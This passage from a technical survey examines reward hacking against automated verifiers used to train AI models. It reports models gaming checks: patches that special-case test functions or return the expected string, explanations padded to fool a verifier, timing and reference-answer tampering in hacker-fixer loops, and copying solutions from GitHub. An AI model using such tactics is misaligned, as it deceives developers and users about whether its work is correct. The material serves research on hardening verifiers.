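Gate rules probably explain part of this. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a program that failed to run earned nothing, so a model would have gained nothing by stalling the tests. Bottman and Oblomkov's results support this explanation, because their models did learn to use an unconfirmed verdict once doing so was rewarded.

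Models may also find easier exploits first. An empty answer or a stock phrase is short and works on every task, while an artifact that exhausts a verifier is harder to construct. Experiments in which stalling the verifier earned no reward cannot show how much this matters.

The third explanation, and a large one, is lack of study. Most of the experiments used answer keys, short unit tests or model judges, which rarely or never return "unknown". The survey found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on math. None of the training experiments used the solver-based tools in SV-COMP, which often time out. Helff and colleagues' design would suit these tools well. Someone could train two copies of a model against the same solver, accepting timeouts for one copy and rejecting them for the other, and count how often each copy makes the solver time out.

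## What do statistics from human-written work predict?

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers who plan to train a model against a solver have to rely mostly on figures like SV-COMP's, which describe work that people chose to submit. These figures give a guarantee about optimized work only if the submitter samples from the measured distribution and selects lightly among the results. How much selection the guarantee allows depends on $\varepsilon$, the share of that distribution that lies in a weak spot.

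### Choosing the best of several draws

Suppose a submitter draws $n$ artifacts from the measured distribution and submits the best one, by any standard. The submission can lie in the weak spot only if at least one of the draws does. Each draw lies there with probability $\varepsilon$, so the chance that the submission does is at most $n\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ten draws give at most 1% and a hundred give at most 10%. With a thousand draws, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. A thousand draws include at least one artifact from the weak spot 63% of the time, and if the submitter's standard favors such artifacts, the submission will then be one of them.

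The bound also holds for someone who resubmits until approval, with the average number of attempts in place of $n$. That average is $1/(p+q)$, so for false accepts the bound exactly equals the flawed share $q/(p+q)$.

At published rates, this guarantee soon becomes useless. In 2026 the best SV-COMP tool for error reachability left 44% of its tasks unsettled, so the bound on unknowns is useless from the third draw on. Wrong proofs are much rarer, at about one in 5,500 solved tasks for UAutomizer. Even if that rate held for a model's programs, the guarantee would be useless after about 5,500 draws, and a model can make that many attempts at one hard task.

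A low average can also hide tasks with a high $\varepsilon$. The value might average 0.001 over a whole collection but be 0.4 for a few tasks in it. A submitter working on one of those tasks has a 40% chance of landing in the weak spot on the first draw.

### Training with a limited divergence

Training moves a model away from the measured distribution, and the earlier lower bound on KL divergence limits how often the model can then land in the weak spot. Let $D$ be the trained model's divergence from the measured distribution, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm, each about 1.44 bits), and let $w$ be the chance that its output lies in the weak spot. With the logarithms separated, the bound is

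$$D \;\ge\; w\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} - H(w), \qquad H(w) = -w\ln w-(1-w)\ln(1-w)$$

The middle term is never negative, and $H(w)$, the entropy of a yes-or-no event, is never more than $\ln 2$. Dropping the middle term and putting $\ln 2$ in place of $H(w)$ leaves

$$w \;\le\; \frac{D+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $D = 1$, the chance is at most 24.5%. Solving the full inequality numerically gives 22.1%, so the simplified bound is only slightly looser here. One nat of divergence is therefore enough to raise the share of outputs in a weak spot from one in a thousand to more than one in five. The formula guarantees nothing from about 6.2 nats upward. It is also too loose for very small divergences, giving 10% at $D = 0$ when the true chance is 0.1%.

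Picking the best of ten draws shows how much the type of limit matters. It makes any artifact at most ten times as likely, so its divergence is at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. The divergence formula gives an upper bound of 43% on the chance of landing in the weak spot, whereas the tenfold cap gives $n\varepsilon$, or 1%. The divergence bound is looser because divergence is an average over all outputs, so a policy can stay within the limit while concentrating its change in one small region. A developer who could cap the increase in every output's probability would get the stronger guarantee.

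### Work outside the measured distribution

Neither bound covers an artifact that the measured distribution never produces. The $n\varepsilon$ bound assumes that every draw comes from that distribution. The divergence bound fails because $D$ is infinite if the trained model gives such artifacts any probability. The measurement doesn't show how the verifier handles these artifacts, and they can be much harder than the measured ones. For example, no practical formula in the SAT Competition's archive was nearly as hard as the ones that a blind search evolved.

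Learning from human writing doesn't keep a model inside the human distribution. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote, which limits the divergence of human text from the model. The bound uses the divergence of the model from human text. Suppose half of a model's programs follow the human distribution exactly and the other half are programs that nobody writes. The divergence that pretraining limits is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats for a whole program, while the divergence in the bound is infinite.

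A developer can avoid this problem by estimating $\varepsilon$ from the model's own outputs before optimization starts. The bounds then apply to repeated sampling from that model and to training that stays close to it.

### Benchmarks with known answers

The way people build a benchmark can also make it unrepresentative. Scoring a verifier requires knowing the right verdict on every task. Solvers are slow to find the verdicts for hard tasks, so benchmark makers often build tasks with known answers, for example by planting a bug in a correct program. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that any fast method of this kind leaves out some tasks.

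A sampler here is a randomized program that outputs an instance of a problem together with its correct yes-or-no label. If the problem is NP-hard and NP and coNP differ, no fast sampler can produce every instance, and the instances it does produce form an easier problem than the original. The proof uses the sampler's random choices as a certificate. Anyone who knows those choices can rerun the sampler and check that it outputs the same instance with the same label. Every instance the sampler can produce therefore has short evidence for its answer, whether yes or no, so the problem of labeling its output lies in both NP and coNP. If the two classes differ, no NP-hard problem lies in both.

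An experiment by Yehuda and colleagues illustrates the risk. They trained a neural network to decide whether, for every possible database, the results of one query include the results of another, which is an NP-complete problem. To make the training data, they labeled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 variants of each by rewriting the queries in ways that preserve the answer. After training on 15 million examples, the network was right on 94.2% of new pairs made the same way. They then tested it on all 537,477,120 pairs of one small size and on 250,000 larger pairs, labeled by a solver. Accuracy fell on both sets and was lowest on the larger pairs, although these had the same balance of yes and no answers as the training data. The network had learned a regularity in how the researchers generated the data.

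Yehuda and colleagues also construct an extreme case of the bias, an artificial NP-hard problem in which the first bit of almost any long instance from a fast sampler reveals the answer. They suspect, but don't prove, that many natural problems have a milder version of this defect.

"Easier" in the theorem means only that the problem is no longer NP-hard. A constructed benchmark can still contain very hard tasks, since factoring, posed as a yes-or-no question, is in both NP and coNP, and the program that crashes on two secret primes has a known verdict. The theorem shows that such a benchmark must be incomplete, but not how much easier it is for any particular tool.

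Hand-written tasks may have a similar bias, because the people who write them usually have a short argument for the right verdict. An optimizer doesn't need a label, because it learns only from the verifier's verdict. Yehuda and colleagues note that methods such as reinforcement learning fall outside their theorem for this reason. A model rewarded for approval can therefore produce artifacts that nobody, including the model, has evidence to judge correct or incorrect.

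### Human and AI work under the same tools

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct comparison of a solver's timeout rates on human-written and AI-written programs, though it did find several partial comparisons.

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares C++ programs written by people with programs written by three language models. Sanitizers, which watch a running program for errors such as invalid memory access, reported problems in 8.2% to 10.3% of the models' programs and in 2.2% and 3.0% of two sets of human programs. After adjustment for correctness, the odds of a report were 2.15 times as high for the models. But when the model checker ESBMC searched for flaws with a solver, the odds of a failure were 0.75 times as high for the language models, among programs on which it reached a verdict. Since 60% of the human programs failed, that ratio corresponds to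 a failure rate of about 53% for the language models. The ratio leaves out programs that ESBMC couldn't settle, so it would look just as favorable if the language models' flaws were concentrated there.

Two other studies count timeouts on AI-written material without a human comparison. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) tests annotations that state what a C program should do, which a verifier turns into formulas for several solvers. Annotations from two conventional tools led to few timeouts, and those from a DeepSeek model were close behind. Annotations from a GPT model led to the most, especially with the solver Alt-Ergo, possibly because vague specifications leave the solver more to search. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) asks models to write state machines that satisfy a logical specification. The model checker nuXmv timed out on 41 of GPT-5's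 candidates, and all 41 timed out again when the researchers gave each a fresh ten-minute run. These machines could be correct or flawed, and without human-written machines for the same specifications, we can't tell whether they were hard to check because of the tasks or because GPT-5 wrote them.

AI-written proofs tend to be longer than human-written ones. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) covers Verus, a tool that uses a solver to verify Rust programs. On 688 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, the model added a median of 24 lines of proof and human experts added 9, with a median overlap of 6.5% of lines. The model often couldn't predict which facts the solver could establish unaided, so it wrote out many for Verus to sort through. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that model-written solutions in Dafny, a language with a built-in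 verifier, were 63.2% longer than manual ones. Automatically removing unneeded lines cut the excess to 10.6%. Extra lines could slow a solver down by giving it more to process or speed it up by supplying steps it would otherwise have to find, so length alone doesn't predict timeouts.

Proofs can also break after changes that shouldn't matter. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) applies Dafny to competition mathematics and finds that reordering the assertions in a model's proof can make verification fail. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) examines whether human proofs in Lean are any more stable.

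Mandiga and Li started from programs with a valid correctness proof and rewrote each program without changing its behaviour, for instance by moving its body into a helper function, swapping the two sides of an addition, or inverting a condition and exchanging its branches. Lean had to confirm in a separate file that the old and new versions always give the same result. They then checked the original proof, unchanged, against the new version. They did this for proofs written by people and by three specialized AI provers with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

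| Proofs by | Tasks shared with the human proofs | Human proofs that still worked | AI proofs that still worked | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 25 | 43.6% | 59.2% | 15.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 21 | 43.5% | 62.4% | 18.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 23 | 43.0% | 63.4% | 20.3 |

Both kinds of proof usually broke when code moved into a helper function. Across all the tasks with proofs, 4.3% of the human proofs survived this change, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of the AI proofs. The human proofs nearly always began by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the move, that step exposed only a call to the helper, and the next step had nothing to simplify. The AI proofs that survived often included a statement that the function equals its original body, which Lean can still confirm by looking inside the helper. The same statement made a proof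 more likely to fail when the body itself changed, for example when the operands of an addition were swapped.

The result is a counterexample to the idea that AI work is always harder on a checker, but it covers a narrow range. The shared tasks were short and had no recursion, and the people who wrote the human proofs wanted only to show that the tasks were solvable. With five attempts per task, the AI provers solved at most 16.4% of the benchmark. The AI provers' broken proofs were also harder to fix. Adding the helper's name to one existing step repaired 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 AI proofs. In Lean, a broken proof causes a correct program to be refused, so these figures bear on how much good work a gate blocks, not on false accepts.

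### How many SWE-bench tasks accept a wrong patch

There is better data on false accepts. Several papers cite a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, accept an incorrect patch. The figure comes from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which has since revised it.

For each of 49 tasks, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. In the first version of the paper, the tests accepted a patch on 14 tasks (28.6%). For the next version, Rajan compared every accepted patch with the developers' fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the supposed exploits were the correct fix,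 which left 11 tasks (22.4%).

A stronger model found far more. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks that accepted a patch whose behaviour differed from the developers' fix. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, because a patch that differs elsewhere might be a valid alternative. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs.

| Model that wrote the patches | Differs on any tested input | Differs on an input in the report |
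|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are identical in every row, so any such percentage depends on both the tests and the attacker, and a rate measured with last year's model can be much too low for this year's. Some accepted patches could hardly have come from a person trying to fix the bug. One applied the fix except when it detected two particular test functions calling it, and another returned the exact string the test expected.

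Rajan sampled the first tasks in the dataset, which cover only 2 of its 12 projects, so the percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark. Models wrote the inputs that exposed the differences, and nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches by hand.

Ordinary submissions get past weak tests less often than deliberate attacks do. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, a single round of attacks got a wrong patch through on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8.0%. Among 1,344 passing patches from leading models on its public leaderboard, a strict review by other models confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. This is a lower bound because the review left 15 other cases undecided.

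Training data falls somewhere between the two. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that repairs code, was trained on patches that had passed each task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches against the correct fixes. On inputs that the bug report describes, 19.4% behaved differently, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the total to be wrong fixes. Two further model reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. The tests had let these patches into the training data, even though nobody had asked for exploits.

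Rajan also found that 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench had passed the exploitable tasks much more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of the difference disappeared when Rajan compared the exploitable tasks with tasks that the attacker could pass by any means, honest or not. A modest effect remained when Rajan pooled three rounds of attacks.

### Measuring a model's first attempts

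If the relevant rate depends on the submitter, the natural step is to measure it on the submitter's own early work. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this before training and then checked whether the measurement held up. (This is not the Zhang of the circuit experiments.)

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang drew 16 solutions to each problem from an untrained 1.5B Qwen model and calculated the problem's *leakiness*: of the solutions that pass the original tests, the share that fail the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model for 400 steps with the original tests as its reward, in five separate runs.

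The audit predicted where training would reward false accepts. Across 216 problems, a problem's leakiness before training and the share of its rewarded solutions that were false accepts had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means identical ordering. Controlling for difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 problems that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded solutions were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The rank correlations for two other small models were 0.81 and 0.70.

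The extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed them in the Qwen runs and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong. Most of the rest involved faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, unusual conventions or time limits.

In Zhang's study of real unit tests, where reward was inflated by 8.37 points and held-out accuracy changed by 0.20, training didn't increase the share of false accepts, which stayed near 15% throughout. Zhang had set no penalty on divergence, so the bounds offered no protection against an increase. The yes/no reward may explain the result, since it is the same for flawed and correct solutions that pass. On 9 of the 11 most persistent problems, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as the trained models did, among solutions that passed. These figures come from 400-step runs. The 800-step runs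 with the two other models also showed no growth in the share of false accepts, although the test of one model was too small to rule out a modest rise.

Sixteen samples are too few to certify a problem as safe. When only 4 of the 16 pass the original tests and none of those 4 fails the extra ones, the true false-accept rate could still be as high as 60%. With 14 clean passes, the typical number for problems the audit marked as clean, it could still be as high as about 23%. Solutions from the training runs later exposed false accepts on 74 problems that had looked clean. The audit ranked problems well, but it did not show that $\varepsilon$ is as small as the bounds require.

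Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so they may have lacked the ability or opportunity to find exploits that an audit of first attempts would miss.

### Measuring how a verifier ranks answers

A developer can also test the verifier on prepared answers, without training a model. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where they could compute the true score exactly. In the task, a model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that caused the decision. The policy is a list of rules based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out which features caused each decision. The true score, which they call faithfulness, rewards an explanation for naming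 all of those features and no others.

They then built faulty versions of this verifier. The *sufficiency* version checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features determine it. An explanation naming exactly those three has a true score of 1, and one that adds five irrelevant features has a true score of about 0.55. The sufficiency verifier gives both full marks. An explanation naming only two of the three has a true score of 0.8, but the sufficiency verifier scores it below the one with eight features.

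*Selection error* measures how often this happens. Arunkumar and colleagues prepared explanations of known quality, paired ones with different true scores, and counted how often the verifier preferred the worse one, with a tie counting as half an error. Selection error is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for a coin flip. They also recorded the *gap sign*, which shows whether the verifier's score is on average above the true score (an optimistic verifier) or below it (a pessimistic one).

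They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a separate run.

| What the verifier checks | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the named features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Whether the relevant features are among those named | 0.132 | 0.692 |
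| The true score, misreading each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The true score, misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The true score, misreading each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

In one run against the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's score for the model's explanations reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, naming about eight features in each by the end of training, compared with about four in runs with the exact score.

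Selection error alone doesn't account for the last row. The verifier that checks only the decision can't tell good explanations from bad, but training against it did less harm than padding did. Every answer soon earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error $s$ by the fraction $u$ of steps on which rewards within a group differ, which a short trial run can estimate:

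$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact score. In the original experiments, $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. If $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, the predicted loss is 0.18 for an optimistic verifier and 0.08 for a pessimistic one. The difference is probably because a model can move toward bad behaviour that an optimistic verifier scores too high, while scoring good work too low mostly wastes training.

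The measure also correctly predicted a result that the researchers had not expected. A language model serving as judge had given the untrained model an average of 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, so they informally predicted that training would exploit the judge. The audit gave the judge a selection error of 0.090 and a slightly negative gap, which suggested little harm, and training ended at 0.865, against an average of 0.871 with the exact score. Similarly, deleting an important rule from the verifier's copy of the policy changed 10% of its decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042, and models trained with a rule missing did as well as those trained on the exact score. The share of wrong verdicts would have been a poor guide here because training responds mainly to how answers rank against each other.

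Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with different software, a second model and several other settings, and found the same pattern but different numbers. Training against the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten new comparisons, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiments, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The two values of $\beta$ fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage per unit of selection error, an estimated 3.2 times as much, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. They had fitted the original formula after the original runs finished, so its close fit to those runs wasn't a prediction. When they trained on 14 real access policies, the tasks were too easy for the model to learn much from, so the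 experiment couldn't measure damage.

This kind of audit needs true scores for the prepared answers, which human graders or a slower verifier would have to supply in most other settings. It also depends on which answers someone thought to prepare. The audit revealed the sufficiency verifier's weakness because Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations. Without them, the measured selection error would have been lower, but the model could still have learned to pad.

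## Can repairing the verifier keep pace?

Developers can use software to generate bad answers they wouldn't think of themselves, and change the verifier whenever one gets through. The drift argument depends on nobody doing this. The flawed share of approved work is $q/(p+q)$, where $q$ is the chance of a false accept and $p$ is the chance of a correct accept. Repair lowers $q$, but harder tasks lower $p$. If $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$, 9.1% of approved work is flawed, and it is still 9.1% if both fall tenfold. To keep that share from rising, repair has to reduce false accepts at least as fast as honest success becomes rarer.

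### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs to find where it fails. Ray applied it to the verifiers with planted bugs described earlier. Each of ten runs used 200 math answers, 500 commands to software tools and 100 short programs. A generator altered simple tasks in known ways, such as adding a contradictory answer, naming the wrong tool, or writing a program that prints the expected text without computing anything. A loose and a strict version of the verifier then checked the same cases, and any case that only the loose one accepted pointed to a possible exploit.

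The loose verifiers accepted 83% of the flawed math answers, 87% of the flawed commands and 56% of the flawed programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray also added the checks one at a time. For math, requiring a marked final answer cut the false-accept rate from 83% to 23%, a check for contradictions changed nothing, and a stricter comparison of numbers cut it to zero. For programs, comparing return values instead of printed text cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests cut it to zero. The time limit was added last, after the rate had already reached zero, so the experiment can't show what it contributes.

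Fuzzing must also measure how much correct work a stricter verifier rejects. Ray's commands and programs were all flawed, so only the math cases could show this. Among existing math checkers, math-verify accepted 10 of 60 flawed answers. A stricter one built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of them and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could read only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for math-verify. Fuzzing's main limit is that it tries only the alterations someone has programmed into it.

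### The hacker-fixer loop

In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave the search for exploits to a language model. They worked with benchmarks in which a model carries out a task on a computer and a program checks the result. Each round has three steps:

1. *Attack.* A model called the hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and the later ones can draw on summaries of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
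2. *Patch.* A second model, the fixer, studies the successful attack and the verifier's code, and edits a copy of the verifier to block the attack.
3. *Validate.* A third model, the solver, attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The hacker attacks the patched verifier in the next round. In the full version, the hacker can read the verifier's code, and the fixers working on different tasks share their patches.

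One test used KernelBench, where a model must write a program for a graphics processor that gives correct results faster than a reference program. The original verifier measures time with an ordinary Python function, so a submission can replace that function with one that always returns zero and appear infinitely fast. Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer on 100 tasks. Because the tasks share a verifier, Zhong and colleagues evaluated the patched verifier on only one of them, the multiplication of square matrices. They collected 15 exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, write 133 attacks based on them. The original verifier accepted 62% of these attacks. The patched verifier accepted none from the eighth round on.

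The patched verifier also withstood stronger models that received no hints. Their attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The weaker model could defend against these stronger models largely because it had more information. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code and the fixers didn't share patches, 52% of the hinted attacks still worked at the end.

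The loop's patches also blocked honest work, though a later correction fixed most of the problem. To save money, the KernelBench run replaced the solver with a stored reference solution, which doesn't use the standard method for loading custom code. The fixer's patches blocked that method while the reference solution kept passing. In the eleventh round, a fixer tested a submission that used the method, saw it fail and narrowed the patch, but later rounds copied the broad version back from other tasks. The final verifier rejected every attack, but also every honest submission from both strong models. Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer a failing honest solution and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The changed verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest submissions and 92% of Claude's, and still rejected every attack.

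The results were weaker on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work. The loop used a model as the solver on these tasks. The success rate of hinted attacks fell from 50% to 39%, and that of unhinted attacks fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

The test on known exploits has several limits. The attackers wrote their submissions once, without seeing the patched verifier or getting any verdicts, whereas a model in training adapts to each verdict. The test also covered only exploits that somebody had already found and published, and the loop's own hacker was still finding new ones when the run stopped after 14 rounds. On one task, it slowed down the reference program, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts on that task, attackers who had no hints and couldn't read the code never tried this. Finally,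 even if the 133 attacks had been independent, zero successes would still allow a true success rate of about 2%. They were based on 15 ideas, so they weren't independent, and the true rate could be higher.

### Attackers who can read the verifier

A follow-up with some of the same authors, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested a harder case. They moved each verifier into a separate sandbox that receives only the submitted files, then ran up to 15 rounds of the loop with small GPT-5.6 models. On 53 KernelBench tasks, attackers that couldn't read the repaired verifier succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. Those that could read it succeeded in 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 63% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 81% (Claude Opus 5).

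The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Round 0 is the verifier after the move to the sandbox.

| Repair rounds | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without the code | Attacks that succeed with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
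| 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repairing the verifier repeatedly worked better than repairing it once. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks and repaired the verifier once, attackers with access to the code still succeeded at least 72.5% of the time. A single repair can miss attacks that appear only after easier ones are blocked, as happened in a KernelBench task that asks for a fast way to average the rows of a large table. The hacker first overwrote the saved reference answers, then read them, then altered the reference program. After the fixer blocked these attacks, the hacker returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during timing. The fixer made the verifier check every timed run. The hacker then computed the answer once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input. The fixer gave each run a new input, and the next three attacks failed.

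A submitter in training usually can't read the verifier's code, but it may receive thousands of verdicts. That puts it somewhere between the two kinds of attacker, and neither paper measures where.

To keep honest work passing, Zeng and colleagues replayed known solutions and ran a fresh solver after each patch. With these checks, 91.2% of honest attempts passed, compared with 71.2% without any validation. The model fees they recorded averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench.

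### What stricter tests refuse

Benchmarks for software repair show similar trade-offs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the leading systems' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that an inspection before the main evaluation found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the developers' own fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests.

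Existing tests can also be too strict. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 2,001 training tasks from SWE-Gym and found that 55% had a test that rejected some correct fix, for instance because it called a private function that the bug report never mentions. After they repaired or removed these, 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed on the remaining tasks were wrong.

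Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different versions of the collection. Training on the audited tasks raised scores on two held-out benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points compared with the original tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false accepts made no detectable further difference. This agrees with Zhang's small-model experiments, where replacing weak tests had a 0.20-point effect. In both cases, stricter tests made the reward more accurate but did not noticeably improve the model. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues' result can't show what a thorough repair would do, because their added tests missed three quarters of the false accepts.

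### Defences compared

A gate that uses several verifiers can approve work if any sound verifier proves it correct, or only if all of them accept it.

| Defence | Weak spot it shrinks | Correct work refused | If the submitter can query it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time limit | Timeouts | Less | A slightly harder artifact restores the timeout |
| Several sound verifiers, one proof is enough | Timeouts and incomplete methods | Less | The submitter needs an artifact that is hard for all of them |
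| Several verifiers, all must accept | False accepts with different causes | More | Weakens, especially if each verdict is visible |
| Fixed hidden checks | Unmodeled cases that the checks cover | More, if they test things the task doesn't state | Weakens with each verdict |
| Fresh random checks | Flaws that appear on many inputs | Little, if they follow the specification | Holds if the gate limits retries |
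| Refusing unknowns | Removes the reward for timeouts and other unknowns | All correct work left unsettled | Holds for unknowns, no effect on false accepts |
| Human review of the remainder | Unknowns | Less, but with delays | Reviewers can be swamped or misled |

Longer time limits help little with the hardest work. If checking time doubles with every five steps of a circuit, raising the limit from 15 minutes to two hours allows only 15 more steps. Longer limits also don't help incomplete methods such as interval analysis.

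Requiring every verifier to accept means refusing more correct work. Three verifiers that each independently refuse 5% of correct work will together refuse about 14%. But the submitter then has to get one faulty artifact past all of them. The false proof of the Collatz conjecture got past two Lean kernels, and formulas that are hard for one solver are sometimes hard for another. Extra verifiers don't help against an error in a specification they share. Any number of them will approve the faulty midpoint if they all treat integers as unbounded.

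Random tests work well against that flaw, since about half of all pairs of non-negative 32-bit integers trigger it. A flaw that appears on 1% of inputs gets past 100 random tests 37% of the time and 500 tests 0.7% of the time. A submitter who can resubmit the same artifact would need about 150 tries to get past 500 tests, so the gate should permanently refuse any artifact that has failed once. Neither random testing nor permanent refusal stops the program that crashes only on two secret primes.

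Hidden checks work only while they stay hidden. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that only 237 of these results held up when GitHub was blocked. In the new version, the verifier undoes any changes a submission makes to the tests. The maintainers also removed the project history that a model could use to recover the fix, and cut off network access while the model works.

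Human review can handle the changes the verifier can't settle only if there are few of them. A team that can review 100 a week would see 1% of them if a trained submitter produced 10,000 a week. Reviewers short of time also become easier to mislead, as the human-feedback experiments found. Reviewing only unsettled changes misses every false accept, because the verifier has already approved those.

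Moya and colleagues tested an alternative, auditing accepted answers during training. A small language model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In the audited runs, some accepted answers were also accurately labeled right or wrong. This second signal pushed the model away from known errors without slowing the rise in the acceptance rate. When a quarter of accepted answers were audited, 95.2% of answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when all were audited. The task had one obvious shortcut, so a sample of errors represented the rest well, and the audits never made mistakes. A verifier with many rare, unrelated flaws would need far more auditing.

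### What the hard-instance theorem leaves to repair

Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem also applies to repaired verifiers, because a patched solver that runs in polynomial time is still a fixed algorithm. Unless NP is contained in BPP, a generator built around the new code can produce formulas that the patched solver gets wrong. Even if a developer stores every formula that has defeated the solver, together with the right answer, the result is a slightly longer program with its own generator. Repair can therefore make errors harder to find, but it can't remove them all.

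The theorem gives some idea of how much computation an attack takes, though only for one method. In the earlier example with formulas of length 1,000, the generator needed at least a trillion steps against a solver that took a million. If developers let the solver take $n^3$ steps instead of $n^2$, it takes a billion steps and the generator needs at least $10^{27}$. With this method, the attacker's computation grows much faster than the verifier's. But other methods may take far less computation, and someone who hides a flaw behind two secret primes needs almost none.

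The errors that remain after repair depend on the verifier. For a sound verifier, the theorem's errors are all unknowns, so a gate that rejects unknowns lets none of them through. The theorem doesn't rule out removing the last soundness bug from a proof checker, which only checks steps that someone else has found. A verifier that accepts whenever it finds no flaw does worse, because the generator's formulas still cause false accepts after every patch. The theorem doesn't cover unmodeled cases, which depend on the specification.

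### Measuring the price

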